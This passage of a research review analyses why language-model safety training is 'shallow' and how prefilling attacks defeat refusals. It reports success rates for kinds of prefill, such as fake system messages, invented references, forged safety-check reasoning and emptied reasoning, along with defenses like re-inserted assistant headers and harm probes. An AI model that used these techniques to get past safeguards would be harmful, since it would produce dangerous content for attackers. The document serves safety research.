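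Bach and colleagues also count "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. They read these as signs of unfinished safety training. However, probabilities add up to 1, so any two models that differ must have some base-favored tokens. The counts were highest at the start of the reply, where training had changed the model's predictions the most, and the most frequent base-favored tokens were punctuation and formatting. The researchers also compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which belongs to an earlier release, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with safety.

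Their decoding experiment is more informative. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating text, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favored more than the chat model did, in proportion to the difference. The success rate of a four-token prefilling attack dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general benchmarks moved by less than two points. If exaggerating the remaining difference between the two models is enough to stop most harmful continuations, post-training probably left a tendency away from harmful text at later positions that is too weak to matter by itself. However, the intervention was strong enough to raise the KL divergence at late positions from about 0.5 to about 6, so some of the failed attacks may have ended in broken text rather than refusals.

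### When the outcome is already settled

The most exact account of reinforcement learning comes from Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, a theoretical paper without experiments. Young assumes that training minimizes expected harm plus a penalty for KL divergence from the base model. Let $H_t$ be the expected harm of a reply, given its first $t$ tokens, if the model finishes it by itself. The gradient of expected harm is then

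$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\!\left[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\!\left(H_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right].$$

Each position contributes a covariance to the gradient, which measures how expected harm varies with the choice of token there. If every possible token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and training does not favor any of them. Young defines the harm horizon as the point after which the harm score can no longer change, and proves that the gradient is exactly zero beyond it.

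Young also defines the harm information at each position as the average variance in $H_t$ that its token accounts for. These values sum to the total variance of the harm score. For the simplified model with $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.98$, the first token accounts for $p(1-p)q^2 = 0.202$ and the rest for $pq(1-q) = 0.014$, so 94% of the harm information is in the first token. When the training pressure is weak, the KL divergence at each position after training is at most proportional to the harm information there. The weak-pressure condition is a serious limit, because safety training takes a model from answering most harmful requests to refusing nearly all of them.

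Real harmful answers don't have such a clear horizon. After 10 prefilled tokens, only a little over half of Llama-2-7B-Chat's continuations were harmful, so the outcome was still undecided. The zero-gradient result can still hold approximately, because the average over $y_{<t}$ covers only openings the model itself produces. A trained model almost always opens with a refusal, after which the outcome is nearly settled. Young's theorem therefore formalizes the sample-counting argument and doesn't provide a separate reason for shallow alignment.

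Because all positions share one set of weights, training that changes predictions for the first tokens also slightly changes later ones. Young argues that these later changes are incidental, meaning unrelated to harm. If so, a chat model may differ from its base model deep into a harmful answer and still be no more likely to stop complying. The decoding experiment by Bach and colleagues gives weak evidence against this for at least one model. A direct test would measure, at each position, both the divergence from the base model and the probability that the chat model stops complying.

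The theory also predicts that training would act on later tokens if the decision came later. Two methods that make a model assess a request before it answers fit this prediction. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety using rewards that a program can verify. The trained models' KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout replies to harmful requests and low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the aligned model diverged from the base model at every position, but so did an unaligned comparison model. *ShallowDefend* attributes this to the reply format, since the base model starts answering immediately. High divergence at late positions can therefore come from a new reply format as well as from deeper safety training.

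### Treating refusal as a state

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, use a Markov chain, which is a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Any language model with a limited context can be written this way if each possible context is a state. Their main example has just two states, refusal ($r$) and everything else ($s$). Before training, the transition probabilities are

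$$Q_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the first row gives the chances of staying in $r$ or leaving it, and the second row gives the chances of moving from $s$ to $r$ or staying in $s$. Each training step adds a steadily shrinking amount to the chance of staying in $r$ and subtracts it from the chance of leaving. They prove that, with a large enough learning rate, 65 steps bring the chance of leaving a refusal below 1%.

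The theorem omits a correction needed to keep probabilities from exceeding 1. With the learning rate in Kao and colleagues' example, the chance of staying in $r$ goes from 0.70 to 0.77 and then 0.84, and passes 1 at the sixth step. They acknowledge that the values can grow too large and rescale them in their experiments.

The theorem also addresses a different question, how much training makes a refusal permanent. In the example, training never changes the second row of the matrix, so it has no effect on a reply that is already in $s$, the state for everything other than a refusal. The example therefore reproduces shallow alignment without explaining it. It also greatly overestimates how often a reply recovers from a prefill. A reply that starts in $s$ has a 0.2 chance of moving to $r$ at each step, so about 89% would reach a refusal within 10 steps. Real models recover much less often, because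 a growing harmful answer makes a refusal less likely, and the single state $s$ can't represent that.

The chain also assumes that a model can't leave a refusal once it has started one, which is true only if nobody tampers with the reply. When Lyu and colleagues inserted a short piece of a harmful answer partway through a refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT gave harmful replies more than 75% of the time. Protecting the first few tokens doesn't help against this, since they were already a refusal.

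### An efficient solution for undisturbed replies

Young concludes that shallow alignment is "not a bug". Training can move a model only a limited KL divergence from the base model, which Qi and colleagues call a "budget", because every departure risks damaging the model's other abilities. If a model always writes its replies from the beginning, changing the opening prevents harm with the least divergence. Changing how it continues harmful answers that it almost never starts would add divergence for little gain.

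This argument is mostly right about ordinary use, but the shallow solution isn't quite the best one under Young's own objective. If each reply's probability can be set freely, the exact solution multiplies the base model's probability of every reply by $e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Harm}}$ and rescales, where $\lambda$ is the weight the objective gives to harm. The table compares this solution with the best one that changes only the first token, again starting from $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.98$, with $\lambda = 7$.

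| Solution | Harmful opening ($p$) | Harmful answer after that opening ($q$) | Harmful replies overall | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the first token | 0.24% | 98% | 0.24% | 1.20 |
| Exact optimum | 4.6% | 4.3% | 0.20% | 1.16 |

Under the exact optimum, the model sometimes starts to agree but then usually refuses. A prefill that supplies the opening would succeed 4.3% of the time against this solution, compared with 98% against the shallow one. But the exact optimum's objective value is only about 4% lower, and the two solutions would score almost the same on an ordinary safety test. Training that stops once the harm rate is low is therefore unlikely to move from the shallow solution to the exact optimum. Shallow alignment is better described as near-optimal than as the optimum. The objective also contains no term for what happens when someone else writes the opening.

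The problem also affects models that don't allow prefilling, because a reply can get past the opening in other ways, such as ordinary random sampling. A setting called temperature controls how evenly a program draws among the possible tokens, and a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds between any two of them. In the earlier example, the probability of a harmful first token would rise from 0.1% to about 3%, and the model would then usually continue the harmful reply. When Qi and colleagues used an attack that samples repeatedly under varied settings, it succeeded on 54.9% of their harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and on 84.3% of a second set of instructions.

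An attacker who controls only the user's message can also change how the model's reply begins. Qi and colleagues tried the older automated search for odd strings of characters, and it succeeded on 36.5% of the same harmful requests.

Fine-tuning bypasses the refusal opening more permanently than prefilling does, and customers can do this by accident even when their data is harmless. Once that opening is weakened, the rest of the response depends on predictions that post-training changed little from the base model.

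## What happens to refusal as the prefill grows longer?

A prefill supplies the opening tokens of a reply, where post-training has changed a model's predictions the most. To measure how much resistance is left at each point in a harmful answer, researchers lengthen the prefill a few tokens at a time and plot the share of harmful replies, or of refusals, against the prefill length $k$. In most chat models tested this way, refusal has largely disappeared by about 25 tokens. Reasoning models are harder to place on such a curve because they write out their reasoning before the answer, and an attacker can prefill either.

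### Llama-2 over forty tokens

Qi and colleagues measured this curve for Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2024. They took 330 harmful answers from the altered GPT-3.5-Turbo, prefilled the first $k$ tokens of each, let the chat model finish the answer, and had GPT-4 judge the result. The second column of the table gives their averages over three runs, and the third is calculated from those averages.

| Prefill length | Harmful replies | Chance of turning back at each token since the previous row |
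|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 0% | |
| 5 | 42.1% | |
| 10 | 51.5% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 0.9% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 0.1% |

To get the third column, suppose that at each token $t$ of a harmful answer the model has a chance $h_t$ of turning back to a refusal, and that it never resumes the answer afterwards. If someone supplies the first $k$ tokens, the chance that the model never turns back is

$$S(k) = \prod_{t>k} (1-h_t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{S(j)}{S(k)} = \prod_{t=j+1}^{k} (1-h_t) \quad \text{for } j<k.$$

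Within the first five tokens, the model returns to refusing almost every time. The ratio of attack success rates for prefills of 5 and 10 tokens is 42.1/51.5, or 0.82, so the model would return to refusing 18% of the time somewhere in tokens 6 to 10, or about 4% per token. The chance falls to 0.9% per token over the next ten tokens and to about 0.1% after that, although this last step is smaller than the variation between runs.

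The calculation assumes that Llama-2's own harmful continuations would resemble GPT-3.5-Turbo's text. The judge doesn't have to be perfect, because missing a fixed share of harmful replies lowers the ratio's numerator and denominator by the same proportion.

Little refusal remained after a 20-token prefill, then, but 43% of replies didn't count as harmful even after 40 tokens. Most of these were probably not refusals, since only replies with GPT-4's top harm score counted as harmful, and even the Llama-2-7B base model had a harmful rate of just 68.6% without a prefill. The harmful rate is probably levelling off near the highest this test would show for a model of that size.

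That ceiling matters when summarizing the curve with a single number. One natural choice is the threshold length, or k50, which is the prefill length at which half of the continuations are judged harmful. Linear interpolation between the points at 5 and 10 tokens gives a k50 of about 9 tokens for Llama-2-7B-Chat. But if GPT-4 had been a little stricter about what counts as harmful, and had cleared one in eight of the replies it marked as harmful, the curve would have stopped just under 50% and the model would have had no k50. If the threshold is instead the length at which the curve reaches half of its ceiling, it lies between 3 and 4 tokens.

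### Longer prefills and newer models

Models that refuse reliably seldom write long harmful answers, so for *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service until it complied with every request in four collections of harmful requests. Its median answer was about 3,600 tokens long. They cut each answer off after a chosen number of tokens, gave the opening to another model as a prefill, let that model write 50 more tokens, and searched those tokens for stock refusal phrases.

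On AdvBench, one of the four collections, a 25-token prefill reduced refusal from about 100% to under 10%. This was true even of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models that OpenAI released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing at longer prefills, but with 100 prefilled tokens it refused less than 25% of the time. After 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests, depending on the collection. Refusals did not return with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. These results put k50 below 25 tokens for most of the models and below 100 for Claude Sonnet 4.

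Much of the effect seems to come from the form of the prefill, not from any information in it. Zhang and colleagues report that 100 to 200 tokens of generic or placeholder text were enough to get Claude to continue, sometimes for more than 4,000 tokens. A sample answer from their fine-tuned model agrees, restates the request and promises a thorough guide before it reaches any substance. If that sample is typical, a 25-token prefill from this source contains only that kind of opening, so the models stopped refusing before any harmful content appeared in their own turn.

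Most of the gap between the two curves could come from what each study counts. In the newer study, fewer than 10% of replies refused after 25 tokens, while in the older one only 57% were harmful after 40 tokens. Suppose that of 100 continuations, 57 are fully harmful, 8 contain a stock refusal, and the other 35 are vague, wrong, off topic or only mildly harmful. Qi and colleagues would report an attack success rate of 57%, and Zhang and colleagues a refusal rate of 8%, for the same replies.

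The 50-token window has an effect in the same direction. A model that continues for 60 tokens and then refuses counts as not refusing, and so does one that declines in unusual words. The two studies also used different models and texts. Llama-2-7B-Chat is an old and cautious model, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers may have led it to continue less strongly than the long, emphatic answers of the fine-tuned GPT model would have. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

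The refusal curve measures the depth of refusal more directly than the harm curve, because it falls to about zero and its halfway point doesn't depend on how well the model answers. The harm curve is better for judging the danger. Neither curve measures the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that this signal stayed intact in four small models while refusals collapsed.

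Curves like these don't seem to exist yet for the models of late 2026. Newer studies mostly test one or two lengths. *J-Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defense, uses one short fixed opening and one 500-token prefill, written for each request by a version of Gemma-3-27B with its refusals removed. Testing two lengths can show that a defense works against both short and long prefills, but it can't locate a threshold between them. Access to prefilling is also shrinking. Anthropic's newest models reject prefills, and OpenAI's main interfaces ignore a partly written reply and start a new one.

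### Fifty models and 23 kinds of prefill

The broadest evidence on current open-weight models comes from Struppek and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI, who varied the content of the prefill but not its length. They tested 50 models with 23 kinds of prefill on 179 requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A version of Gemma-3-27B with its refusals removed wrote 20 of the 23 kinds, and simple programs made the other three by scrambling text. Two automatic judges scored each reply without seeing the prefill, and an attempt counted as a success only if both found the reply strongly helpful for the harmful purpose.

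The table shows the results for six large models. Each kind of prefill had five versions, so the researchers also divided their 115 attempts without a prefill into 23 groups of five and reported the best group.

| Model | No prefill, best group of 5 | No prefill, any of 115 | Best single kind, any of 5 | Any of 115 prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528 update) | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
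| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning left empty | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

The last column describes a persistent attacker who keeps trying until something works, and it can be far higher than the rate for a single attempt. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability

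$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1%, five attempts succeed about 5% of the time and 115 attempts about 69% of the time.

The DeepSeek-R1 row shows how far real attempts are from independent. If they were independent, a rate of 83.2% over 115 tries would imply 1.5% per try, and a group of five would succeed on about 7% of the requests, or a few points more for the luckiest of 23 groups. The actual figure was 53.6%, so the model must answer some requests nearly every time and others almost never. For this model, repeated tries mostly succeed on requests it was already likely to answer. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, by contrast, going from the best kind of prefill to all 23 kinds more than doubled the rate.

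*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reuses the same 23 kinds but scores a model by how much a prefill raises its compliance rate on average. A model that always complies with one of the 23 kinds and otherwise always refuses would score 100% on the any-attempt measure, but its average rise would be only about 4 percentage points. The any-attempt measure is more useful for deciding whether to release a model's weights, while the average is better for judging how deep its refusals go, because one unusual opening has little effect on it.

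Across the six models, prefills that imitated internal system messages steering the model toward compliance worked best, with a mean success rate of 73.7%. Invented scholarly references averaged 67.5%, and prefills that started a sequence of instructions for the model to complete averaged 67.3%. A generic sentence of agreement averaged only 19.6%, but one that also named the request averaged 47.1%. Scrambled text had a low success rate.

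A sentence of agreement that names the request is only a little longer than one that doesn't, yet it worked more than twice as often. The number of tokens in a prefill is therefore a poor predictor of whether the attack works unless the content is comparable. Cutting one fixed text at different points, as in the Llama-2 and *Any-Depth Alignment* curves, avoids most of this problem. Even then, the later tokens contain a different kind of content, because an answer usually introduces what it will say before saying it.

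Larger models were no safer against prefills. Without a prefill, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 1B model gave a harmful reply to 64.2% of requests in its best group of five tries, compared with 23.5% for the 405B model. With the most effective kind of prefill, the figures were 87.2% for the 1B model and 91.1% for the 405B model. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, larger models did worse, with any-attempt rates of 69.8% at 4B, 77.7% at 30B and 84.4% at 235B.

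Struppek and colleagues also prefilled base models. Llama-3.1-8B's base version went from 42.5% in its best group of five tries without a prefill to 88.3% with the best kind of prefill. The base model had little or no refusal training for the prefill to get around. More likely, the prefill made an answer the probable continuation, when the model might otherwise have continued with something else. Part of the rise in a chat model's curve may have the same cause, and that part would not be evidence about post-training. Testing a base model at the same prefill lengths would show how large that part is, but neither Qi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues appear to have used one as a control for their curves.

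### When the model reasons before it answers

A reasoning model first works through the request in text between special markers, often hidden from the user, and then writes its answer. If an attacker writes a harmful opening for the reasoning, the model can still turn toward refusal as it reasons, or open the answer with a refusal. Suppose, for example, that after such an opening a model goes on reasoning toward compliance 60% of the time, but opens the answer with agreement in only 5% of those cases. It then gives a harmful answer 3% of the time. An attacker who leaves the reasoning empty and writes the opening of the answer removes both opportunities to refuse.

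Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, sent 100 harmful requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5, and prefilled the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer, or both. For the reasoning prefill, an uncensored model wrote a complete harmful line of reasoning, which they inserted as if the target model had produced it.

Inserted reasoning alone had a success rate of about 0% on all three models. Starting the answer with a short, fixed sentence of agreement succeeded on 19% of requests with DeepSeek and 78% with Gemini. An opening that named the request raised these rates to 56% and 83%. Combining reasoning with an opening succeeded on 99% of requests for the most vulnerable model. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted throughout, giving harmful replies to 1% of requests with either kind of opening.

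The failure of inserted reasoning closely fits the account of shallow safety alignment if the position that matters is the start of the answer, not the start of the turn. The model had a full plan for a harmful answer in its context but still refused, because it chose the answer's first tokens itself. Brůna and colleagues also attribute the result to the token probabilities at the point where the inserted text ends. In one of their examples, a model refuses a request after inserted reasoning but complies with the same request when the reasoning is followed by an unfinished sentence of agreement.

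An experiment in *Any-Depth Alignment* supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues interrupted harmful answers by inserting a new assistant header, then let the model continue. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time and Gemma-2-9B between 79% and 94%. A marker that signals a new beginning restores most refusals, however much harmful text comes before it. Refusal may therefore depend more on the number of tokens since the last such marker than on the number since the start of the reply, and for a reasoning model it is natural to count $k$ from the beginning of the answer.

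*Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* has several weaknesses. Its judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was also one of the models tested, although it agreed with a human on 92% of replies in the one condition that a researcher rescored by hand. Only DeepSeek's interface let the researchers write into the real reasoning. For Gemini and Claude, they put imitation reasoning markers in the answer, and the models may not have treated the text as reasoning. All the prefills were short, so Haiku 4.5's 1% could mean that its refusals hold even after long prefills, or that they would fail at an untested length, as Claude Sonnet 4's did by 100 tokens. It could also come from prefill awareness, which Brůna and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation.

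Struppek and colleagues placed their prefills at the start of the reasoning and got very different results, mainly because the model had to write most of the reasoning itself. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models typically wrote the harmful content in the reasoning and then often refused in the answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these replies as successful attacks because the reasoning tended to contain well-organized instructions. This makes sense for open-weight models, whose users can read the reasoning. A company that hides the reasoning would be better protected than these rates suggest.

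### Qwen3-Next Thinking and gpt-oss

Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, resisted prefilling attacks best of the six large models in the table. At least one prefill worked against it on 75.4% of the requests, compared with more than 96% for each of the other five models. The most effective single kind of prefill worked against it on only 32.4%.

These numbers depend heavily on the rule that both judges must agree. One judge alone would have put the best kind at 87.7%, and the other at 97.2%. For Qwen3-Next Instruct, the version that answers without separate reasoning, the two judges gave 88.8% and 99.4%, and requiring agreement gave 87.2%, only slightly below the lower figure. So for the Thinking model, the judges often flagged different replies. This may be because replies that plan a harmful answer and then decline to give it are easy to disagree about. The Thinking model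 may well be more robust, but much of its apparent advantage consists of replies that one judge considered harmful and the other did not.

The resistance also weakened when the prefill imitated the way this model usually reasons about whether a request is harmful. The attack's success rate rose from 32.4% to 54.8%, and ending the reasoning right after the prefill raised it to 83.8%.

The gpt-oss models show more clearly that a reasoning model's resistance comes from its reasoning. With prefills at the start of the reasoning, only 25% of the requests led to a harmful reply from the 120B model in at least one of 115 attempts. The model usually noted briefly that the request broke the rules and then refused. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the answer, that share was 100% for the 120B model and 99.4% for the 20B model.

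Even without a prefill, removing the reasoning made attacks succeed more often. The 120B model's any-attempt success rate was 0.6% with reasoning and 29.6% with the reasoning left empty. The model apparently relies on a safety check it writes out in its reasoning. A prefill that imitated this check but reached the wrong conclusion succeeded 92.2% of the time, so the model follows the check even when someone else wrote it.

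Skipping the model's reasoning lowers the quality of its answers. On a set of maths problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 96.2% normally and between 10 and 54 points less under almost all of the prefills that left the reasoning empty. The prefill that imitated a safety check lowered the score by only 4.8 points, because the model could keep reasoning after it. The harmful requests in this study mostly called for factual knowledge. On requests that need long chains of reasoning, the empty-reasoning attack would probably produce worse answers than its success rate suggests.

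### Does outcome-based reinforcement learning make refusal deeper?

Developers train reasoning models partly with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which scores the final result of a reply. This training might be expected to deepen refusal, because a model that learns to correct its mistakes in a long chain of reasoning could also learn to stop partway through a harmful answer.

The Qwen models offer some support. For all three sizes of Qwen3-2507 and for Qwen3-Next, the Thinking version resisted prefills better than the Instruct version. The most successful single kind of prefill worked on 26% to 43% of the requests with the Thinking versions and 77% to 92% with the Instruct versions. But the two versions differ in reply format as well as training, and the Instruct versions may also have had reinforcement learning. The disagreement between the judges also affects the Thinking versions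 most. On the 235B Thinking model, each judge alone gave a rate above 90%, and the two together gave 43%.

Qwen3-30B, an earlier model that can work with or without reasoning, can be compared with itself, which removes differences in training. On a second collection of 313 harmful requests, the best single kind of prefill succeeded on 42.8% when it opened the reasoning and on 82.1% when it opened the answer with the reasoning skipped. The model's training made its answers no harder to hijack than those of ordinary chat models, and its extra resistance depended on having the reasoning stage. The gpt-oss results show the same pattern more strongly.

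Reasoning doesn't always protect a model, either. DeepSeek-R1 is known for its outcome-based training, and skipping its reasoning lowered its any-attempt success rate without a prefill from 83.2% to 14.0%. Prefills also worked better at the start of its reasoning than at the start of its answer. The best kind reached 96.1% in the reasoning and 66.5% in the answer, though part of this gap comes from counting harmful text in the reasoning as a success. Still, learning to reason gave DeepSeek-R1 another place to write harmful content, while gpt-oss learned to use its reasoning to check the request.

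Outcome-based training can therefore move the decision to refuse into the reasoning, where a model has more time to recover, if developers also reward the model for considering safety there. These tests give no evidence that such training makes the model better at refusing once a harmful answer has begun. A direct test would compare one model before and after reinforcement learning, with the reasoning fixed and the answer prefilled at a range of lengths. Struppek and colleagues left the systematic study of prefill length to future work.

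## Does a prefill bring back the base model, or a compliant assistant?

Most of the evidence suggests that, after a successful prefilling attack, a chat model is still the assistant that post-training produced and has only stopped refusing. Researchers sometimes describe the attack as a return to the base model. This can mean that, a few tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model's next-token probabilities are close to the base model's, or that the chat model now behaves as the base model would, continuing whatever kind of document the text resembles. The reply alone is rarely enough to tell a compliant assistant from a base model, because the base model would often have written a similar answer.

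### What would tell them apart

A base model that reads a courteous, well-organized opening usually continues in the same manner. Lin and colleagues found that a few words in an assistant's style made a base model answer like an assistant. So if a chat model writes a well-organized harmful answer after a prefill, the style could come from either post-training or the prefill. A judge who scores only harmfulness would count both cases as the same success.

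Close probabilities don't settle the matter, because small differences add up over a reply. Let $P$ be the chat model and $Q$ the base model, both continuing the same prefill of $k$ tokens for $T$ more tokens. The divergence between their whole continuations is the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over text that the chat model writes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{reply}} \,\|\, Q_{\text{reply}}) = \sum_{t=k+1}^{k+T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

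A per-token divergence curve can look close to zero while the chat and base models write recognizably different replies. If the divergence averages 0.1 per token over 200 tokens, the total is 20, so a typical continuation by the chat model is about $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times as probable under the chat model as under the base model.

It is better to test the model on something that a base model does badly. For example, a developer could start the reply to a harmless recipe request with a sentence of agreement, let the model finish the reply, and then continue the conversation.

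| Test | Base-like behavior | Compliant assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Manner and ending | May drift into the style of a web page, add reader comments or invent the user's next message | Keeps the assistant's manner and ends its turn |
| Later instruction, such as "now in French, in three sentences" | May continue the text instead of obeying | Follows the instruction |
| Unrelated question in the next turn | Answers in whatever way the document suggests | Answers as usual and still refuses other harmful requests |

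No published study seems to run all of these tests on one model at several prefill lengths, so the evidence is indirect. For example, Struppek and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b still solved most maths problems, as an assistant would, after a prefill that imitated a safety check.

Running a chat model without its chat format shows what a real return to base-like behavior looks like. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers for user and assistant turns. Instead of writing a poem, the model treated the request as a field in a programming notebook's data file and wrote the rest of the file. Sometimes this happens inside the assistant's turn too. When a user's whole message was the software placeholder "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 continued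 with many lines of Python code.

A prefilling attack leaves the chat format in place and usually produces an orderly answer to the user's question. These answers look much more like a compliant assistant's than like the notebook file. However, the prefill also supplies the topic and tone, so a base model might produce similar answers.

### What keeps the answer going

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Alex Kwon examined what makes a chat model continue a harmful answer after a prefill. Attention lets a language model use earlier tokens as it processes each token. When Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the response back to the prefill in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, its refusal rate rose by 21 percentage points. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other text didn't have this effect.

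Kwon then repeated the test on a base model. Blocking attention to the prefill reduced the share of continuations with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. A 7B base model showed the same pattern. The prefill therefore seems to work on both base and chat models through their ordinary tendency to write what fits the preceding text. This supports the claim that the chat model uses the base model's mechanisms when it continues a harmful answer.

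The models can still differ in what they do when that influence is disrupted. In another experiment, Kwon replaced the chat model's hidden state (the list of numbers a network computes for each token at each layer) at the start of the prefilled response with an average state taken from the end of harmful prompts. The model then refused 100% of the harmful requests. An average state from the end of benign prompts had the same effect, so Kwon rejected the result as evidence about harm and attributed it to generic disruption. The result still suggests that the refusing assistant remains under the prefill, since the model went back to refusing when the prefilled text was interrupted.

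Kwon also found a small effect specific to safety training that the general mechanism didn't explain, but could not fully establish how this effect works. Kwon detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

### Reopening the assistant's turn

In the tests of long prefills, a new assistant header brought back most refusals even after 500 tokens of harmful text. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues use this as a defense that doesn't change the network. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, their software copies the conversation, adds the markers that open a new assistant turn, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and stops the original reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and lets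 the reply continue.

The model appears to reconsider the conversation at the inserted header and decide whether to refuse based on its content. The header doesn't simply push the model to refuse. With the checks running, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 0.6% of questions on seven sets of ordinary questions. On harmless questions written to sound dangerous, its refusal rate was 6.2% with the checks and 14.0% without them.

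Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the position where the model learned to refuse. In post-training, a refusal usually comes right after an assistant header, so the header tokens become a strong cue for deciding whether to refuse. A prefill puts text between the header and the next token the model generates. The model keeps the decision rule but no longer reaches a position where the rule strongly affects its output. The new header creates such a position again.

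A base model, which answers most harmful requests, would have no such rule to restore. The result is good evidence that a prefill suspends the assistant's refusals without erasing them. The model may still not refuse in the middle of an uninterrupted reply. The refusal curves for the same models fall to near zero within tens or hundreds of tokens, so a refusal that only a new header would bring out doesn't protect users who continue a prefilled answer.

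### A signal that lasts longer than the refusal

Zhang and colleagues also measured whether the network distinguishes harmful replies from benign ones when it doesn't refuse. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a hidden state $h$ and computes

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ but leaves the language model unchanged. Because the classifier only adds up weighted numbers, it can succeed only if the hidden state already contains the distinction in a simple form.

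They cut replies off at 500 tokens and sampled a point every 25 tokens. At each point, they inserted the assistant header and recorded the hidden state at one of its tokens, usually the word that marks the speaker as the assistant. This gave 600,000 examples for training and 60,000 for validation. The probes distinguished harmful from benign replies with over 99.5% accuracy on the validation set, across several families of chat models. Probes that read the last token of the reply did consistently worse. Any special token from the header worked much better than a line break.

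The harmful training examples all came from the same fine-tuned GPT model as the test prefills, while the benign ones came from two other collections. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that model's long, emphatic style.

Their tests of attacks through the user's message are more convincing. The attacked model wrote the harmful answers itself, so the GPT model's style can't explain the results. Without a defense, four such attacks succeeded on Gemma-2-9B more than 50% of the time on average. With the probe checking every 25 tokens, the rate dropped to 2%. The probe flagged only 0.4% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous, though it may still use other surface cues.

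*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes the same difficulty with probes that read only the user's request. The probes easily separated harmful from benign requests in a Llama-3-8B model and in two versions with safety training, even though the models differed in how safely they replied. But the two kinds of request came from different datasets, so the probes may have picked up their source, topic or phrasing.

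High probe accuracy also doesn't establish that post-training created the signal. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests probes trained on the hidden states of base models from four families. The probes detected harmful requests about equally well in each base model's chat-tuned successor, and in a reasoning model made from it. The direction the probes read had rotated by up to 35 degrees during further training, but most of the signal stayed accessible. The base models therefore distinguished many harmful requests before any safety training. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful, so part of the signal is probably vocabulary.

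Post-training seems to add a connection between this information and the decision to refuse. The results for a DeepSeek reasoning model fit this account. The new header restored fewer refusals in this model than in better-aligned ones, but the probe still caught nearly 100% of the harmful prefills, so the model represented the harm without reliably acting on it.

Depth in tokens is how far into a reply post-training still changes what the model writes, while depth in representation concerns what the network computes there, whether or not it affects the output. Zhang and colleagues' probe still detected harmful replies after prefills of 2,500 tokens, although the chat models had stopped refusing at much shorter prefills. Even after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B on harmless instructions, the probe caught over 99% of harmful replies with 100-token prefills.

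A prefill can't erase the harm signal in the request. No token can affect the hidden states of earlier ones, so, as Kwon points out, the states computed for the user's message are exactly the same with and without a prefill. Their influence on the reply can still vary. Kwon used a weakened prefill, with which the model still refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and tested whether the strength of the harm signal, measured with a probe, predicted which ones it refused. The probe scored a refused request higher than an answered one in 63% to 72% of pairs, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal still mattered when the prefill was weak, but at full strength the prefill overrode it on almost every request.

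### The prefill as evidence about a character

The persona selection model explains the continuation differently. Marks and colleagues propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The language model then predicts what the Assistant would say next. On this view, when a reply opens with agreement, the most likely explanation is that the Assistant is complying, so the language model continues as a complying Assistant would.

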